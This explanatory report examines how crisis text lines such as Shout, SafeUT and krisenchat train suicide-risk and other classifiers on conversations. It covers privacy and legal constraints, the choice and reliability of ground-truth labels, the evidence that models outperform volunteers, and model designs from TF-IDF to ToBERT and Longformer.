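Those notes were hard to protect because doctors copy text from one note to the next, and repetition encourages memorisation. About a third of the matching text was only template wording. Scrubbing conversations is worthwhile because it would leave an attacker with no name to type in, but a distinctive detail, such as the lifeboat, might serve the same purpose.

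The risk also depends on what the model produces. A classifier returns a score, so extracting text from it is difficult. Liu and colleagues' model was first trained to fill in hidden words across the whole Shout dataset and may retain traces of that text. But Ronaghi and colleagues cite an earlier attempt to recover patients' names and conditions from a similar model, which largely failed. Shout's practice simulator carries more risk because it writes messages in the style of a texter and could show a volunteer a real person's sentence. Developers can test for this by planting invented sentences in the training data and checking whether the model completes them.

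There is also a mathematical safeguard, differential privacy, which adds random noise during training to limit the influence of any one record. Let *D* and *D′* be two datasets that differ in one record, *M* the training procedure and *S* any set of possible results. The procedure is ε-differentially private if, for every such *D*, *D′* and *S*:

P(*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*) ≤ e^ε × P(*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*)

Under differential privacy with ε = 0.1, including a record can make any result at most about 10.5% more likely. A text line should define a record as everything one texter has written. If it counts each conversation separately, the guarantee for somebody who has texted 20 times weakens from ε to 20ε. Xue, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Privacy-Preserving Mental Health Support with Large Language Models*, combined a version of this method with synthetic counselling dialogues and found that attackers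 were less able to tell which conversations were in the model's training data. The noise that differential privacy adds usually reduces accuracy, most of all for rare cases, such as texters at imminent risk.

### A prediction is a new sensitive fact

If Leah never mentions autism but a model labels her conversation "autism diagnosis: yes", the model has added sensitive information to the dataset that wasn't in the transcript. Somebody reading her messages might take half an hour to wonder about autism, but anyone with access to the new column can find every conversation with that label in a second. A correct label also makes Leah easier to identify, and a wrong one gives her a diagnosis she doesn't have.

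Personal facts can often be inferred from mental health conversations. In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026) simulated 240 chats in which a language model played a person with a known profile and was told to keep personal details private. A second model tried to infer 21 facts about the person. It offered an answer for nine of them on average, and its first guess was right 76.5% of the time. Some of these facts were stated outright, so the figure covers disclosure as well as inference. The second model also found evidence for about nine facts per conversation in real counselling transcripts, but the researchers had no profiles to check those answers against.

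Removing the passages that would let a model infer a diagnosis would leave little worth studying, because those passages often explain why the person texted. Protection therefore has to come from controlling which predictions researchers make and what happens to those predictions afterwards.

### When scrubbed text is still personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the UK's version of it apply to information about an identifiable person, but not to anonymous information. Under Recital 26 of the GDPR, the test is whether anyone is reasonably likely to identify the person, given the cost, the time and the available technology. An AI agent that costs a few dollars per attempt makes identification more likely, so text that was anonymous in 2020 may no longer be. Guidance from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) describes a "motivated intruder" who has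 internet access but no special skills, and such a person can now use an AI agent.

Whether a text counts as personal data can also depend on who holds it. After a Spanish bank failed, an EU agency invited comments from shareholders and, without telling them, passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte with codes instead of names. In September 2025 the EU's highest court (CJEU) ruled that such data are not always personal data for every holder, because the recipient may have no way to identify anyone. But the agency still had to tell people about the transfer, since it could identify them when it collected their comments, according to the CJEU's *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept* (2025). The ruling concerned a separate law for EU bodies, but the definitions match those in the GDPR, as the law firm Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition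 of Pseudonymisation* explains.

Under this ruling, a text line's scrubbed conversations could be anonymous for a university but remain personal data for a charity that can match them to phone numbers. Either way, the charity would have to tell texters that the university receives their conversations. The ruling binds services in the EU such as krisenchat and 113. UK courts may take it into account but don't have to follow it.

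Article 9 of the GDPR gives extra protection to health data, generally including inferred health data. In 2022 the same court held that Article 9 applied to publishing the name of an official's partner, because the name could indirectly reveal sexual orientation. In a 2023 case against Meta it added that the protection doesn't depend on whether the information is correct. A prediction of autism that somebody can link to Leah is therefore health data even if she isn't autistic. Article 9 doesn't list age or gender identity, so Liu and colleagues' predictions of those don't clearly qualify. This is odd, because a texter might mind a prediction about gender more than one about autism.

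UK law also has a research exemption that allows the use of health data without consent, but it generally doesn't cover decisions about particular people. A service that predicts which texters are autistic to produce a statistic can't rely on that exemption to flag individual texters later.

### Automated decisions and emergency triage

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. The computer isn't deciding alone if a supervisor reads a flagged conversation and chooses what to do, but it may be if the supervisor always follows the score. In a 2023 case about credit scores, the EU court treated the score itself as the decision because lenders relied on it heavily.

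The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22. It allows most automated decisions if people can find out about them, contest them and ask for a human to intervene. The stricter rule still applies to significant decisions that use health data, which need either explicit consent or both a substantial public interest and a contract or legal authority.

Shout's automated ranking of incoming messages is the most likely candidate, because it draws on what people write about their health. A few extra minutes in the queue are probably not a significant effect, but waiting so long that the texter gives up might be. If the ranking did count, the public interest Shout relies on would not be enough by itself. The courts don't seem to have considered such a case.

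The EU's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk systems, including risk management, data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. High-risk systems include AI that classifies emergency calls, sets priorities for sending police, firefighters or medical aid, or triages emergency patients (Annex III, point 5(d)). These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they now apply from 2 December 2027, with a grace period for some systems already on the market.

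A model that helps decide whether to send an ambulance to a texter would clearly fall under point 5(d). A model that orders the queue might, depending on whether a message to a text line counts as an emergency call. Classifiers that only pick finished conversations for training review, or produce population totals, appear to fall outside it. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) have a section on point 5(d), but even the final version will not be binding. Some Annex III systems are exempt from the high-risk class because they pose little risk, but the exemption does not cover systems that profile people, as a suicide-risk score does.

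The Act covers companies and charities outside the EU that supply AI systems there, so an American supplier of a triage tool for a German text line would have to comply. It doesn't apply to a service that Shout runs only in the UK.

### US rules for a non-profit text line

The main US health privacy law, HIPAA, covers insurers, contractors that handle data for covered organisations, and healthcare providers that make certain electronic transactions, such as billing an insurer. A free text line run by volunteers normally bills nobody, so HIPAA does not cover it. A service that employs clinicians, as SafeUT does, may be covered depending on how it is organised. Researchers also use HIPAA's standards to remove identifying details from the conversations of services it does not cover. One standard, Safe Harbor, requires an organisation to remove 18 types of identifier. The other requires an expert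 to certify that the risk of re-identification is acceptably low, as *A survey of automatic de-identification of longitudinal clinical narratives* (2018) describes. The expert route suits crisis conversations better because they can contain identifying details, such as Leah's lifeboat, that are not among the 18 types.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive practices, including broken privacy promises, but its general powers don't extend to genuine non-profits. The FTC could pursue a for-profit partner such as Loris.ai but probably not Crisis Text Line, which is a serious gap because Crisis Text Line makes the promises to texters.

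Some states go further, so an American texter's protection depends heavily on where they live. Washington's My Health My Data Act has no general exemption for non-profits, and its definition of health data expressly includes information that an algorithm infers from non-health data. It gives people the right to have their data deleted and allows them to sue. The Act exempts de-identified data only if the holder publicly commits not to re-identify anyone and binds recipients by contract to do the same. California's main consumer privacy law, by contrast, applies only to for-profit businesses.

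### What a reviewer should ask for

A reviewer, such as a member of an ethics committee, should first ask for a written purpose that names each attribute the researchers will predict and who will see the results. "Improving the service" is too broad because it could cover both estimating how many texters are children and flagging individual texters as children. If the purpose changes, the researchers should have to go through review again.

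The reviewer should also ask how well the scrubbing works on this dataset. If someone reads *n* randomly chosen conversations and finds no identifiers, then with 95% confidence, the share of all conversations that contain them is below about 3/*n*. Finding none in a sample of 300 therefore still allows for identifiers in up to about 1% of conversations, or about 2,700 in the Shout snapshot. Staff should then try to re-identify a few texters using a model that runs on the secure server, because sending transcripts to an outside AI service would itself be a disclosure.

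Where researchers need only a total, the software can label a conversation, add one to the relevant count and immediately discard the label. Researchers should withhold very small counts and avoid publishing totals that differ by a single person. If a count of autistic texters falls by one after Leah's conversation is removed, anyone who knows about the removal learns that the model had labelled her autistic.

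The charity needs a link between phone numbers and scrubbed conversations to find and delete Leah's text in the research copy when she sends LOOFAH, but keeping that link makes the data easier to trace to her. A sensible compromise is for the charity alone to hold the link while the study runs, pass on deletion requests, and then destroy both the link and the research copy on a fixed date. That would be stricter than Shout's current policy of keeping anonymised data indefinitely.

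The contract should forbid researchers from re-identifying texters, combining the conversations with other datasets or passing them on. In the UK, re-identifying people from de-identified personal data without permission is a crime, though people who test whether the de-identification works have a defence. The ban on reuse should also cover any model trained on the conversations.

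## Choosing what counts as the right answer

Once researchers can open the scrubbed conversations, they need a label for each one, but nobody knows the true suicide risk. Leah told Tom that she had thoughts of suicide but no plan, and Tom ticked one box. She may have hidden a plan, or she may have been in less danger than her words suggested. Researchers therefore have to choose something they can observe and treat it as the right answer, and a classifier's accuracy only measures how well it predicts that label. They have five main options.

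| Label | What it measures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteer's risk ladder | What the texter disclosed and the volunteer ticked | Danger that the volunteer didn't ask about or forgot to record |
| Counsellor's overall rating | One professional's judgement of the whole conversation | How another counsellor would have judged it |
| Emergency intervention | What the service did | People in danger who left early or agreed to a safety plan |
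| Expert's later reading | What a trained reader finds in the transcript | Anything the texter didn't write |
| Later suicide attempt | What the person went on to do | Danger that passed, and attempts that nobody reported |

### What the volunteer ticked

In Shout's volunteer report, an unticked "plan" box can mean that the texter said no, that the volunteer never asked, that the texter left before the question came up, or that the volunteer rushed the form. Volunteers see the ladder boxes only in the roughly one-third of conversations that involve suicide, but Cahn had a timeframe label for nearly every conversation, so most of the blanks must have been counted as "no".

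According to *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls*, operators at Lebanon's national helpline use five questions from the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale, a standard interview that runs from a wish to be dead up to a specific plan with intent to act on it. They have separate codes for questions they didn't ask, questions the questionnaire told them to skip and questions the caller didn't answer. The researchers labelled a call high risk if the operator had marked any of the three upper items as present. If at least one item had no answer and the rest were marked absent, they excluded the call. This removed 16 calls for the high-risk label and 32 for a milder one. Counting the blanks as "no" would have kept these calls but might have trained the model to overlook people at risk.

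Duplicate records in the Lebanese data also provide a check on how reliable such labels are. The researchers found more than one service record for 171 calls, and in 17 of these (10%) the answers about suicidal thoughts differed between records. That is a high rate for what should be copies of the same answers, although some of the duplicates may be later corrections. Combining several items into one label also makes some errors worse, because a single mistaken tick makes the whole call positive. A missing tick often changes nothing because the operator ticked another item.

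### What the service judged or did

A counsellor's overall rating can reflect more than the ladder. SafeUT's counsellors choose between low risk, moderate risk, high risk and emergency referral, and they consider how intense the texter's suicidal thoughts are and whether the texter has access to lethal means. They may also know about the texter's earlier conversations. The model is given only the current conversation, so it can't fully reproduce their ratings.

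Broadbent and colleagues merged the top three ratings into a single "higher risk" label, partly because the separate groups were small. Of the 879 conversations with that label, 554 were rated moderate risk and only 117 led to an emergency referral. A classifier that does well on this label may mostly have learned to tell moderate risk from low, which is useful for choosing conversations to review but does little to identify who needs emergency help.

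Sahar labels a chat as imminent risk if, during the chat, the volunteer and an on-call supervisor agree to involve the police or Israel's online child protection bureau. Because two people must agree, one of them a licensed professional, careless labels should be rarer than with a tick-box. But the label also reflects the service's rules. Levi-Belz and colleagues found that language about a specific plan and intent was the strongest predictor of imminent risk, and they acknowledge that this is partly because volunteers must pass such disclosures to a supervisor. A classifier can therefore do well by learning those rules. Suicidal thoughts without a plan also predicted the label, even though they don't routinely lead to a rescue, which suggests that the label reflects more than the rules.

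The same study found that chats with depressive language were less likely to get the imminent label. Every chat in the comparison involved some suicide risk, and people who described long-standing misery were less likely to be in the kind of emergency for which Sahar calls the police. The finding therefore doesn't mean that depression protects people from suicide.

### What the person did later

Only one of the five labels, a later suicide attempt, tests whether anyone can predict suicidal behaviour. Text line studies almost never have data on later attempts, because texters are anonymous and services such as Shout don't contact them again.

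In *Deep Learning and Large Language Models for Audio and Text Analysis*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2024) studied 1,284 callers to a Beijing telephone hotline from 2015 to 2017. Operators called them back a day, a week, a month and three months after the first call and asked whether they had attempted suicide since. If the caller couldn't come to the phone, the operator asked a relative who answered.

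During the first call, operators had also scored each caller's risk on a 16-point scale that covers suicidal thoughts, depression, past attempts and nine other factors. In the test group, the scale put 60% of the callers who later attempted suicide in the high-risk category, along with 59% of those who didn't, so it was no better than guessing. A language model given summaries of the calls flagged 90% of the callers who later attempted suicide and 38% of those who didn't. If the operators' scores are typical, a classifier could match helpline workers' ratings perfectly and still be useless for predicting attempts.

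The evidence for this is thin. The test group had 46 callers, but the percentages for the scale match a total of only 37. The 95% confidence interval for that 60% runs from 36% to 85%. Nearly half of the callers later attempted suicide, which must be far above the usual share, and the researchers included only people with complete follow-up interviews. The paper gives the follow-up period as 12 months in one place and 90 days in another.

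A larger study would still face the problem that operators act on their own ratings. They make safety plans with callers at imminent risk, or contact the family or the police. If a caller gets this help and makes no attempt, the hotline may have saved a life, but the rating will look like a false alarm in the data. Some callers also attempt suicide after showing few warning signs. The operator and the language model both gave a 13-year-old girl who had stated no intent or plan a score of 6 out of 16, and follow-up showed that both had rated her too low.

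### How often experts agree with volunteers

An expert who reads the transcript afterwards has more time than the volunteer did but can't ask the texter anything. The value of the expert's label also depends on how researchers collect it. *CRADLE Bench* (2025) is a collection of examples for testing whether models detect mental health crises. In the first three rounds of labelling, two clinicians labelled each example independently, and the team settled their disagreements and refined its rules before letting one person label alone. *Beyond the Flag* (2026) uses 516 posts. The two psychiatrists who checked its labels worked from a written guide without a practice round, because practising together would have drawn them towards the private interpretation of the colleague who wrote it. Neither project used helpline conversations, but a text line could use either method.

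The best agreement study on a text service comes from Sahar. Three clinical psychologists sorted 600 chats into non-suicidal, general risk and imminent risk without seeing the volunteers' labels. Levi-Belz and colleagues report a Cohen's kappa of 0.731 between psychologists and volunteers. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. If *p*ₒ is the observed share of agreement and *p*ₑ the share expected by chance, then:

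κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) ÷ (1 − *p*ₑ)

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The sample had 200 chats from each of the volunteers' three categories, so the psychologists and volunteers would agree on one third of the chats by chance. A kappa of 0.731 therefore means they agreed on 0.731 × ⅔ + ⅓ ≈ 0.82 of the chats, or about 490 of the 600, and disagreed on about 110.

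That level of agreement is respectable for such a hard judgement, and it is more credible because the psychologists couldn't see the original labels. They may still have had clues to them, since a volunteer who has involved the police might mention it in the chat. A single kappa also doesn't show which categories they confused, and mistaking imminent risk for general risk matters more than most other errors.

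The even split also makes missed cases of imminent risk look rarer than they are. Suppose volunteers label 100 of 10,000 chats as imminent, and psychologists would find imminent risk in 2% of the rest. The volunteers would have missed 198 cases, nearly twice the number they labeled imminent. In a sample with 400 chats from the other two categories, the same 2% would appear as just eight disagreements.

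### Does the Shout model beat volunteers?

In the thesis abstract, Cahn describes the model as having "likely better performance at predicting suicide risk than trained CVs" (crisis volunteers). This is possible even though the model learned from the volunteers' own ticks. Suppose every volunteer makes a random mistake in one conversation out of ten. A model trained on enough conversations could learn the pattern behind the correct labels and be right every time. Tested against the volunteers' labels, it would still score only 90%, because the other 10% of those labels would be wrong.

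Random mistakes of this kind are called label noise. Cahn suspects the Shout data contain a lot of it, partly because the model matched volunteers on whether a conversation involved depression only 76.2% of the time, although the topic should be fairly easy to spot. Volunteers may also just disagree about when sadness counts as depression. But if volunteers share a mistake, such as overlooking indirect hints about suicide, the model learns it too. A test against their labels then counts the mistake as correct, so only new labels can reveal it.

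Cahn therefore asked Shout's experts to re-read 20 conversations, focusing on whether the texter had a timeframe for suicide. The model and the volunteer had agreed on ten and disagreed on ten. The experts' answer matched the model's in 15 conversations and the volunteer's in nine. Because the question was yes/no, the experts must have sided with the model in eight of the ten disputed conversations and rejected the shared answer in three of the ten undisputed ones.

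The comparison of 15 with nine greatly exaggerates the model's lead, because Cahn deliberately chose a sample in which the model and the volunteers disagreed on half the conversations. They seldom disagree in ordinary use. On the related question of whether the texter has the means, they gave the same answer in 94.9% of test conversations. If they disagree about the timeframe in 5% of conversations, and experts back the model in 80% of those, the model's lead is 5% × (0.8 − 0.2) = 3 percentage points, compared with 30 in the sample. The 80% comes from only ten conversations, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 44% to 97%, and experts could side with the volunteers more often than not.

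The expert labels were also weak. Cahn had asked two reviewers to read every conversation independently, but only one reviewer read each conversation. Cahn later discussed some of the conversations with both reviewers on a video call. In four of them, a reviewer had recorded no means although the texter had described a plan that strongly implied them. In another, the reviewer had ticked thoughts and means but no plan, although the texter had said what they wanted to do. The reviewers said some of these were their own mistakes.

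The reviewers could also see the volunteers' original answers, because Shout's platform made it impractical to hide them. This would normally pull a reviewer towards the volunteer's answer and so understate the model's lead, but reviewers who know they are checking volunteers may look harder for faults. Some disagreements probably came from different standards of proof, since the coaches Cahn spoke to worried more about recording risk that wasn't there, while volunteers worried more about missing it.

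The re-review was a good reason to run a proper test, but it can't support the claim in the abstract. Cahn started a larger review, in which five reviewers were to read 100 conversations, 25 each of the model's correct flags, correct non-flags, false alarms and misses, as judged by the volunteers' labels. The results didn't arrive before the thesis was due. Neither the abstract of the 2024 journal version, *Novel application of deep learning to evaluate conversations*, nor Ralton's summary for Imperial mentions this review or any advantage over volunteers. Either could have left out a result that appears in the article itself, but it would be odd to omit a clear advantage for the model.

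SafeUT's check was larger and less favourable to the model. Four reviewers re-read 65 conversations in which the model's rating differed from the counsellor's. The model had missed 32 that the counsellor rated higher risk, and the reviewers agreed with the counsellor on 17 of these and rated the other 15 lower risk. The remaining 33 were false alarms, which the counsellor had rated lower risk, and the paper reports the reviewers' ratings of them inconsistently. Its table lists 13 as higher risk, but its text says that the reviewers considered only 40% to be lower risk. The table is probably right, because its figures for the misses match the text and 13 of 33 is 39.4%, which suggests that somebody swapped "higher" and "lower" in the sentence.

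According to the table, the reviewers sided with the model in 28 of the 65 disputes (43%), but according to the text, they did so in 35 (54%). Both rates are well below the eight out of ten at Shout. Shout's higher rate may be due to chance, since the sample was small, or SafeUT's clinical social workers may label more accurately than volunteers do.

Some of SafeUT's disputed labels may have no right answer. Reviewers found that texters had discussed suicidality in 24 of the 32 conversations that the model missed, but also that the texter's original problem had been resolved by the end in 20 of the 32. Counsellors were told to rate the whole encounter, and a texter who arrives in danger and leaves calm could reasonably get either label. A service should ask its staff to record both the highest risk during the conversation, which it needs to check its assessments, and the risk at the end,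 which it needs to decide whom to follow up.

Broadbent and colleagues also didn't re-read any conversations on which the model and the counsellor agreed, so they would not have found any danger that both had missed. Cahn did include such conversations, and the expert rejected the shared answer in three of them. This suggests that the model and the counsellor can make the same mistake, although some of the three rejections may have been the expert's own errors.

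### When nobody asked

Suppose Leah had written only that everyone would be better off without her, and Tom had moved on to her coursework. He wouldn't have ticked "suicide", the ladder boxes wouldn't have appeared, and the dataset would list her as having no suicidal thoughts. A classifier trained on many such conversations learns that remarks like hers mean low risk unless a volunteer follows them up. When researchers test it on another conversation like this, its prediction of low risk matches the volunteer's report, so they count it as correct.

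This circularity is most damaging when the goal is to find risk that volunteers missed, which is the use that matters most to Shout's supervisors. The conversations in which volunteers missed risk have the wrong label in both the training data and the test data.

Because the ladder's questions come in a fixed order, a model can use a question about timeframe as a shortcut to the other three labels. A model can reasonably use the texter's replies to these questions, because many people disclose danger in them, but it is a problem if the model treats the absence of questions as evidence of safety.

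Cahn's simplest model, which used basic features such as the length and speed of a conversation, predicted whether the texter had the means with an MCC of 0.35, compared with 0.79 for the best model. Cahn attributes this to staff escalating high-risk conversations, which then run longer or get quicker replies. If that is right, the simplest model was partly detecting the service's reaction to risk.

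Experts can have the same problem. Cahn's reviewers mostly looked for the correct ladder questions and tended to overlook risk that a texter had made clear without being asked them. Expert labels therefore don't remove the circularity if the experts are grading the volunteer's technique rather than the texter's risk.

This matters more if helpline workers often fail to ask. Broadbent and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Mishara and colleagues that found no assessment of suicide risk in over half of telephone crisis calls. At the Lebanese helpline, 90 of the 528 calls with usable records had no answer to any of the five questions. The researchers excluded those calls, which kept false labels out of the training data but means the model's results don't cover them.

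Because the model depends on procedure, Cahn suggested that uncertain predictions could point coaches to poor risk assessments. Predictions should have little uncertainty when volunteers ask clear questions. One way to measure uncertainty is to run the model ten times, each time with a random 10% of its internal signals switched off, and see how much the scores vary. The reviewers of the 100 conversations were also going to judge how well the volunteers had assessed risk, which would have tested the idea. The method seems more likely to catch unclear questions than missing ones, because a model that associates silence about suicide with safety will consistently give low risk scores, even to texters who are at risk.

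A service can measure how much its classifier relies on the volunteer by deleting the volunteer's messages, or cutting each conversation just before the first ladder question, and seeing how much accuracy drops. Some drop is to be expected, because texters often make their most important disclosures in reply to the volunteer.

The most direct test is to have two experts read a random sample of conversations in which nobody asked about suicide, without seeing the volunteer's report. The sample must be large, because if 2% of those conversations contained missed risk, 500 of them would include only about ten cases, too few to measure what share the classifier catches. Searching for worrying words first would find cases faster, but it would leave out texters who only hinted at suicide, whom volunteers are most likely to miss.

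## Building a model that reads a whole conversation

When Cahn began work in 2020, the usual way to classify text was to adapt BERT, a neural network that Google had trained on a large amount of general text. BERT-type models accept at most 512 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time. According to Liu and colleagues, 82% of Shout conversations have more than 512 words. The krisenchat chats that Hornstein and colleagues studied averaged 1,889 tokens. A model that processed only the first 512 tokens of Leah's conversation might stop before Tom asked about suicide.

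Labels for age and helpfulness are also scarce, because most texters never answer the survey. Most of the design choices below are meant to work around one of these limits.

### Word counts and short phrases

The simplest useful method, called TF-IDF, ignores the length limit because it only counts words. It gives each word in a conversation a weight:

weight = count × log(*N* ÷ *n*)

Here *N* is the number of conversations and *n* is the number that contain the word. Among 1,000 conversations, a word that appears in all of them gets a weight of 0, and a word that appears in ten gets about 4.6 per use. Cahn dropped words found in more than 40% of conversations or in fewer than 1%. Cahn also counted words in the texter's, volunteer's and automated messages separately, so "suicide" typed by Tom and "suicide" typed by Leah had separate counts. A random forest, which combines the votes of many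 small decision trees, then predicted the label from the weights.

Word counts lose word order. "I don't want to die, I want help" and "I want to die, I don't want help" contain exactly the same words, so they get the same weights.

Cahn's next model, the CNN-RNN, does use word order. It turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for words with similar meanings, and adds a second list that shows who wrote the token. A convolutional network then slides a three-token window along the text and learns to detect short phrases. A recurrent network goes through the results once forwards and once backwards, updating a memory as it goes. It can therefore learn to treat a texter's "no" differently after a question about plans than after a question about music. But its memory of the early messages fades as the conversation gets longer.

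### Processing long conversations with BERT

BERT uses a process called attention instead of such a memory. For each token, it calculates how relevant every other token is and mixes in information from the relevant ones. This lets it connect a word near the end of the text directly to one near the beginning. However, it has to compare every token with every other, so a text four times as long needs 16 times as many comparisons. A text of 512 tokens needs about 262,000, and one of 2,048 tokens needs about 4.2 million.

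Cahn therefore split each conversation into overlapping segments, ran each segment through DistilRoBERTa, a smaller and faster model related to BERT, and tried three ways of combining the results.

- Voting makes a separate prediction for each segment and averages them. This can drown out a brief disclosure: if one segment scores 0.9 and five score 0.1, the average is only 0.23.
- Attention over BERT combines the segments before making a prediction. An extra layer learns how much weight each token's features deserve, so a single sentence can dominate.
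- Transformer over BERT, or ToBERT, runs a second, two-layer network of the same general type as BERT over the combined output of all the segments. It can relate something Leah wrote at the start to something she wrote at the end.

ToBERT still needs more computation for longer texts because its upper network compares every token with every other. These comparisons took up most of the training time, but they were feasible because the upper network has only two layers and the longest conversations had already been removed.

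Longformer, which Liu and colleagues used on the same Shout data, reduces the number of comparisons instead. Most tokens attend only to their neighbours, while a few selected tokens attend to the whole text and carry information across it. With a window of 512 tokens, a conversation of 2,048 tokens needs about a million comparisons rather than 4.2 million. Cahn did not use Longformer, believing that it uses only the words before each token, but the version used on Shout's data learned to fill in hidden words from the text on both sides.

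Another solution is to split the conversation into its individual messages. The classifier that Thomas and colleagues trained at krisenchat turns each message into a list of 768 numbers, and a recurrent network then processes the messages in order. This keeps each message whole, and the network has to carry information across only a few dozen messages instead of a few thousand tokens.

### What each step added

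The table gives Cahn's results for three labels as MCCs, where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The first label, called "capability" in the thesis, is the "means" rung of the risk ladder.

| Model | Has the means | Aged 21 or under | Found it helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length and speed of the conversation only | 0.349 | 0.180 | 0.241 |
| Word counts (TF-IDF) | 0.531 | 0.455 | 0.286 |
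| CNN-RNN | 0.739 | 0.518 | 0.428 |
| BERT with voting | 0.741 | 0.723 | 0.480 |
| BERT with attention | 0.753 | 0.737 | 0.505 |
| ToBERT | 0.783 | 0.751 | 0.537 |
| ToBERT with a larger BERT-type model | 0.793 | 0.761 | 0.531 |

For means, the CNN-RNN accounted for nearly all the improvement over word counts. This fits the way volunteers assess risk, because a small network can detect local patterns such as a direct question followed by a short reply. Switching to BERT with voting added almost nothing, and ToBERT added a little more by connecting distant parts of the conversation.

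The pattern is the opposite for age, where the CNN-RNN was only slightly better than word counts and the large gain came with BERT. A texter's age shows in spelling, slang and subject matter throughout the conversation, and BERT-type models have already learned much about these from other text. This probably matters more for age than for means because far fewer conversations have an age label.

Predictions of helpfulness improved gradually. The length and speed of a conversation predicted helpfulness almost as well as word counts did, so a texter's choice of words seems to reveal little about satisfaction unless a model also accounts for word order.

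The small differences in the table mean little. Cahn tried two ways of giving less weight to tokens that appear in two segments, and also tried leaving them uncorrected. The MCC for means with attention ranged from 0.753 to 0.764 across these three options. The larger version of ToBERT beat the smaller one by about the same amount, 0.010. Still, ToBERT again performed best in the 2024 journal version, according to Ralton. The thesis also reports an MCC of 0.068 for voting on suicidal thoughts, which is almost certainly a typo, since attention over the same segments reached 0.743.

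The comparison also favors the neural networks because Cahn's word-count model used only shallow trees and single words. To predict helpfulness at krisenchat, Hornstein and colleagues added phrases of two and three words to their word-count model, used a stronger tree-based method and ran 250 rounds of tuning. It reached an AUC of 0.69 on the newest 522 chats, against 0.68 for Longformer, although they had preregistered the prediction that Longformer would do better. In earlier tests, BERT-type models that cut the chats off at 512 tokens reached only 0.58 to 0.59, so the improvement came from access to the whole chat rather than from more sophisticated processing.

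The amount of data may explain part of the difference. The krisenchat study had 2,609 rated chats, only 277 of them with negative ratings, while Shout had up to about 27,700 rated conversations. Large networks often need many examples to learn patterns that word counts miss, but the krisenchat suicidality classifier clearly beat a simpler network built on word embeddings after training on about 1,000 sessions. Trained experts had labelled those sessions, and suicidal thoughts are probably easier to detect in a text than satisfaction. A service can check whether it needs a large network by first building a well-tuned word-count model, which takes few resources.

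### Learning 489 answers at once

Cahn trained each neural network to produce 489 outputs for every conversation, rather than training a separate network for each label. The outputs covered the volunteer report, the texter survey, measures of the volunteer's skill, and whether the conversation led to an escalation or an emergency intervention. Cahn reached this number by turning each rating from 1 to 5 into a series of yes/no steps and free-text answers into a yes/no output for each common word. The software also searched for phrases such as "I'm 25" to train the network to detect ages that texters state.

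This method is called multi-task learning, and it can help because learning to predict one label can improve a network's predictions of related ones. The volunteer's answer to "How are you feeling?" is available for nearly every conversation and correlates weakly with the texter's helpfulness rating (MCC 0.196). A network that learns to predict the volunteer's mood may pick up features of the text that also help it predict the scarce ratings.

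Training reduces the loss, a number that measures how wrong the predictions are. For a yes/no label, the loss is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the correct answer. The loss is 0.11 when *p* is 0.9 and 2.3 when *p* is 0.1. Cahn averaged the losses within each question, then averaged across the questions that had an answer for that conversation.

Leah left the texter survey blank, so her conversation adds nothing to the loss for helpfulness or age, whatever the network predicts. The network still learns from her conversation through Tom's report. If the software had counted her blanks as "no", the network would have learned that people who skip the survey found their conversations unhelpful. Leaving out missing labels doesn't fix the risk ladder problem, though, because an unticked box there looks like a real "no" even if the volunteer never asked.

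The averaging also gives common labels much more influence than rare ones. Suppose one conversation in ten has a completed survey, and each conversation has 40 answered questions with the survey or ten without it. The helpfulness question then accounts for 0.1 × 1/40 = 0.25% of the total loss. A box in the volunteer report accounts for 0.9 × 1/10 + 0.1 × 1/40 = 9.25%, which is 37 times as much.

Cahn used the CNN-RNN to test the effect on two labels. For helpfulness, training on all the labels together gave an MCC of 0.428, slightly worse than the 0.448 from training on helpfulness alone. For the timeframe rung of the risk ladder, which has a label in nearly every conversation, training on all the labels was slightly better, at 0.699 against 0.687. Training on all the labels first and then on just one gave the best results for both, 0.467 for helpfulness and 0.711 for timeframe. So training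 on the other labels improved predictions of helpfulness, but only when the model no longer had to fit all the labels at once.

Competition between labels can also worsen predictions of common labels if the network is small. The CNN-RNN was worse than word counts at recognising conversations about depression (0.264 against 0.319), even though it had access to the same words. Volunteers apply this label to nearly every conversation, so training on related labels adds little, and the word-count model used a separate random forest for depression alone. The much larger BERT-type models again did better than word counts.

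These gains are small and come from one network, and Cahn didn't test whether a final round of training on one label would also improve ToBERT. Giving every label its own final round would mean storing and running hundreds of models. A reasonable compromise is to do this only for the few labels whose predictions the service will use.

Multi-task learning also creates a privacy problem. The finished network estimates sexual orientation, disability and everything else in the survey from each conversation, even if the service needs only the suicide risk estimate. Developers can remove the unwanted outputs after training, and a reviewer who has approved only certain predictions should require this.

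### Learning how texters write

A model can learn how texters and volunteers write from transcripts without labels. The software hides some of the words in a passage, the model predicts them from the rest, and the software adjusts the model's weights after each mistake. Google trained BERT this way on general text. Cahn continued the process on Shout conversations before training a model on any labels, as did Liu and colleagues. In a conversation about addiction, Cahn's model once filled in the whole phrase "12-step program", which appeared nowhere else in it.

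Liu and colleagues measured how much this extra training helps. One of Shout's clinical supervisors sorted the 8,844 messages in 169 conversations into six stages: the automated opening and the five that volunteers learn to follow. Longformer then classified each message by stage, given the messages immediately before and after it.

| Share of Shout text used for extra training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
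| None | 0.20 |
| One third | 0.75 |
| All | 0.86 |

Guessing among six stages would give about 0.17, so the model without extra training had learned almost nothing. Even a word-count model should do better than 0.20, because some stages are easy to recognise from a few words, such as "welcome" at the start and "take care" at the end. The training in that run may have failed, as it sometimes does with large networks and few examples. The rise from 0.75 to 0.86 is more believable evidence, and it suggests that even a service with a third of Shout's text would get most of the benefit.

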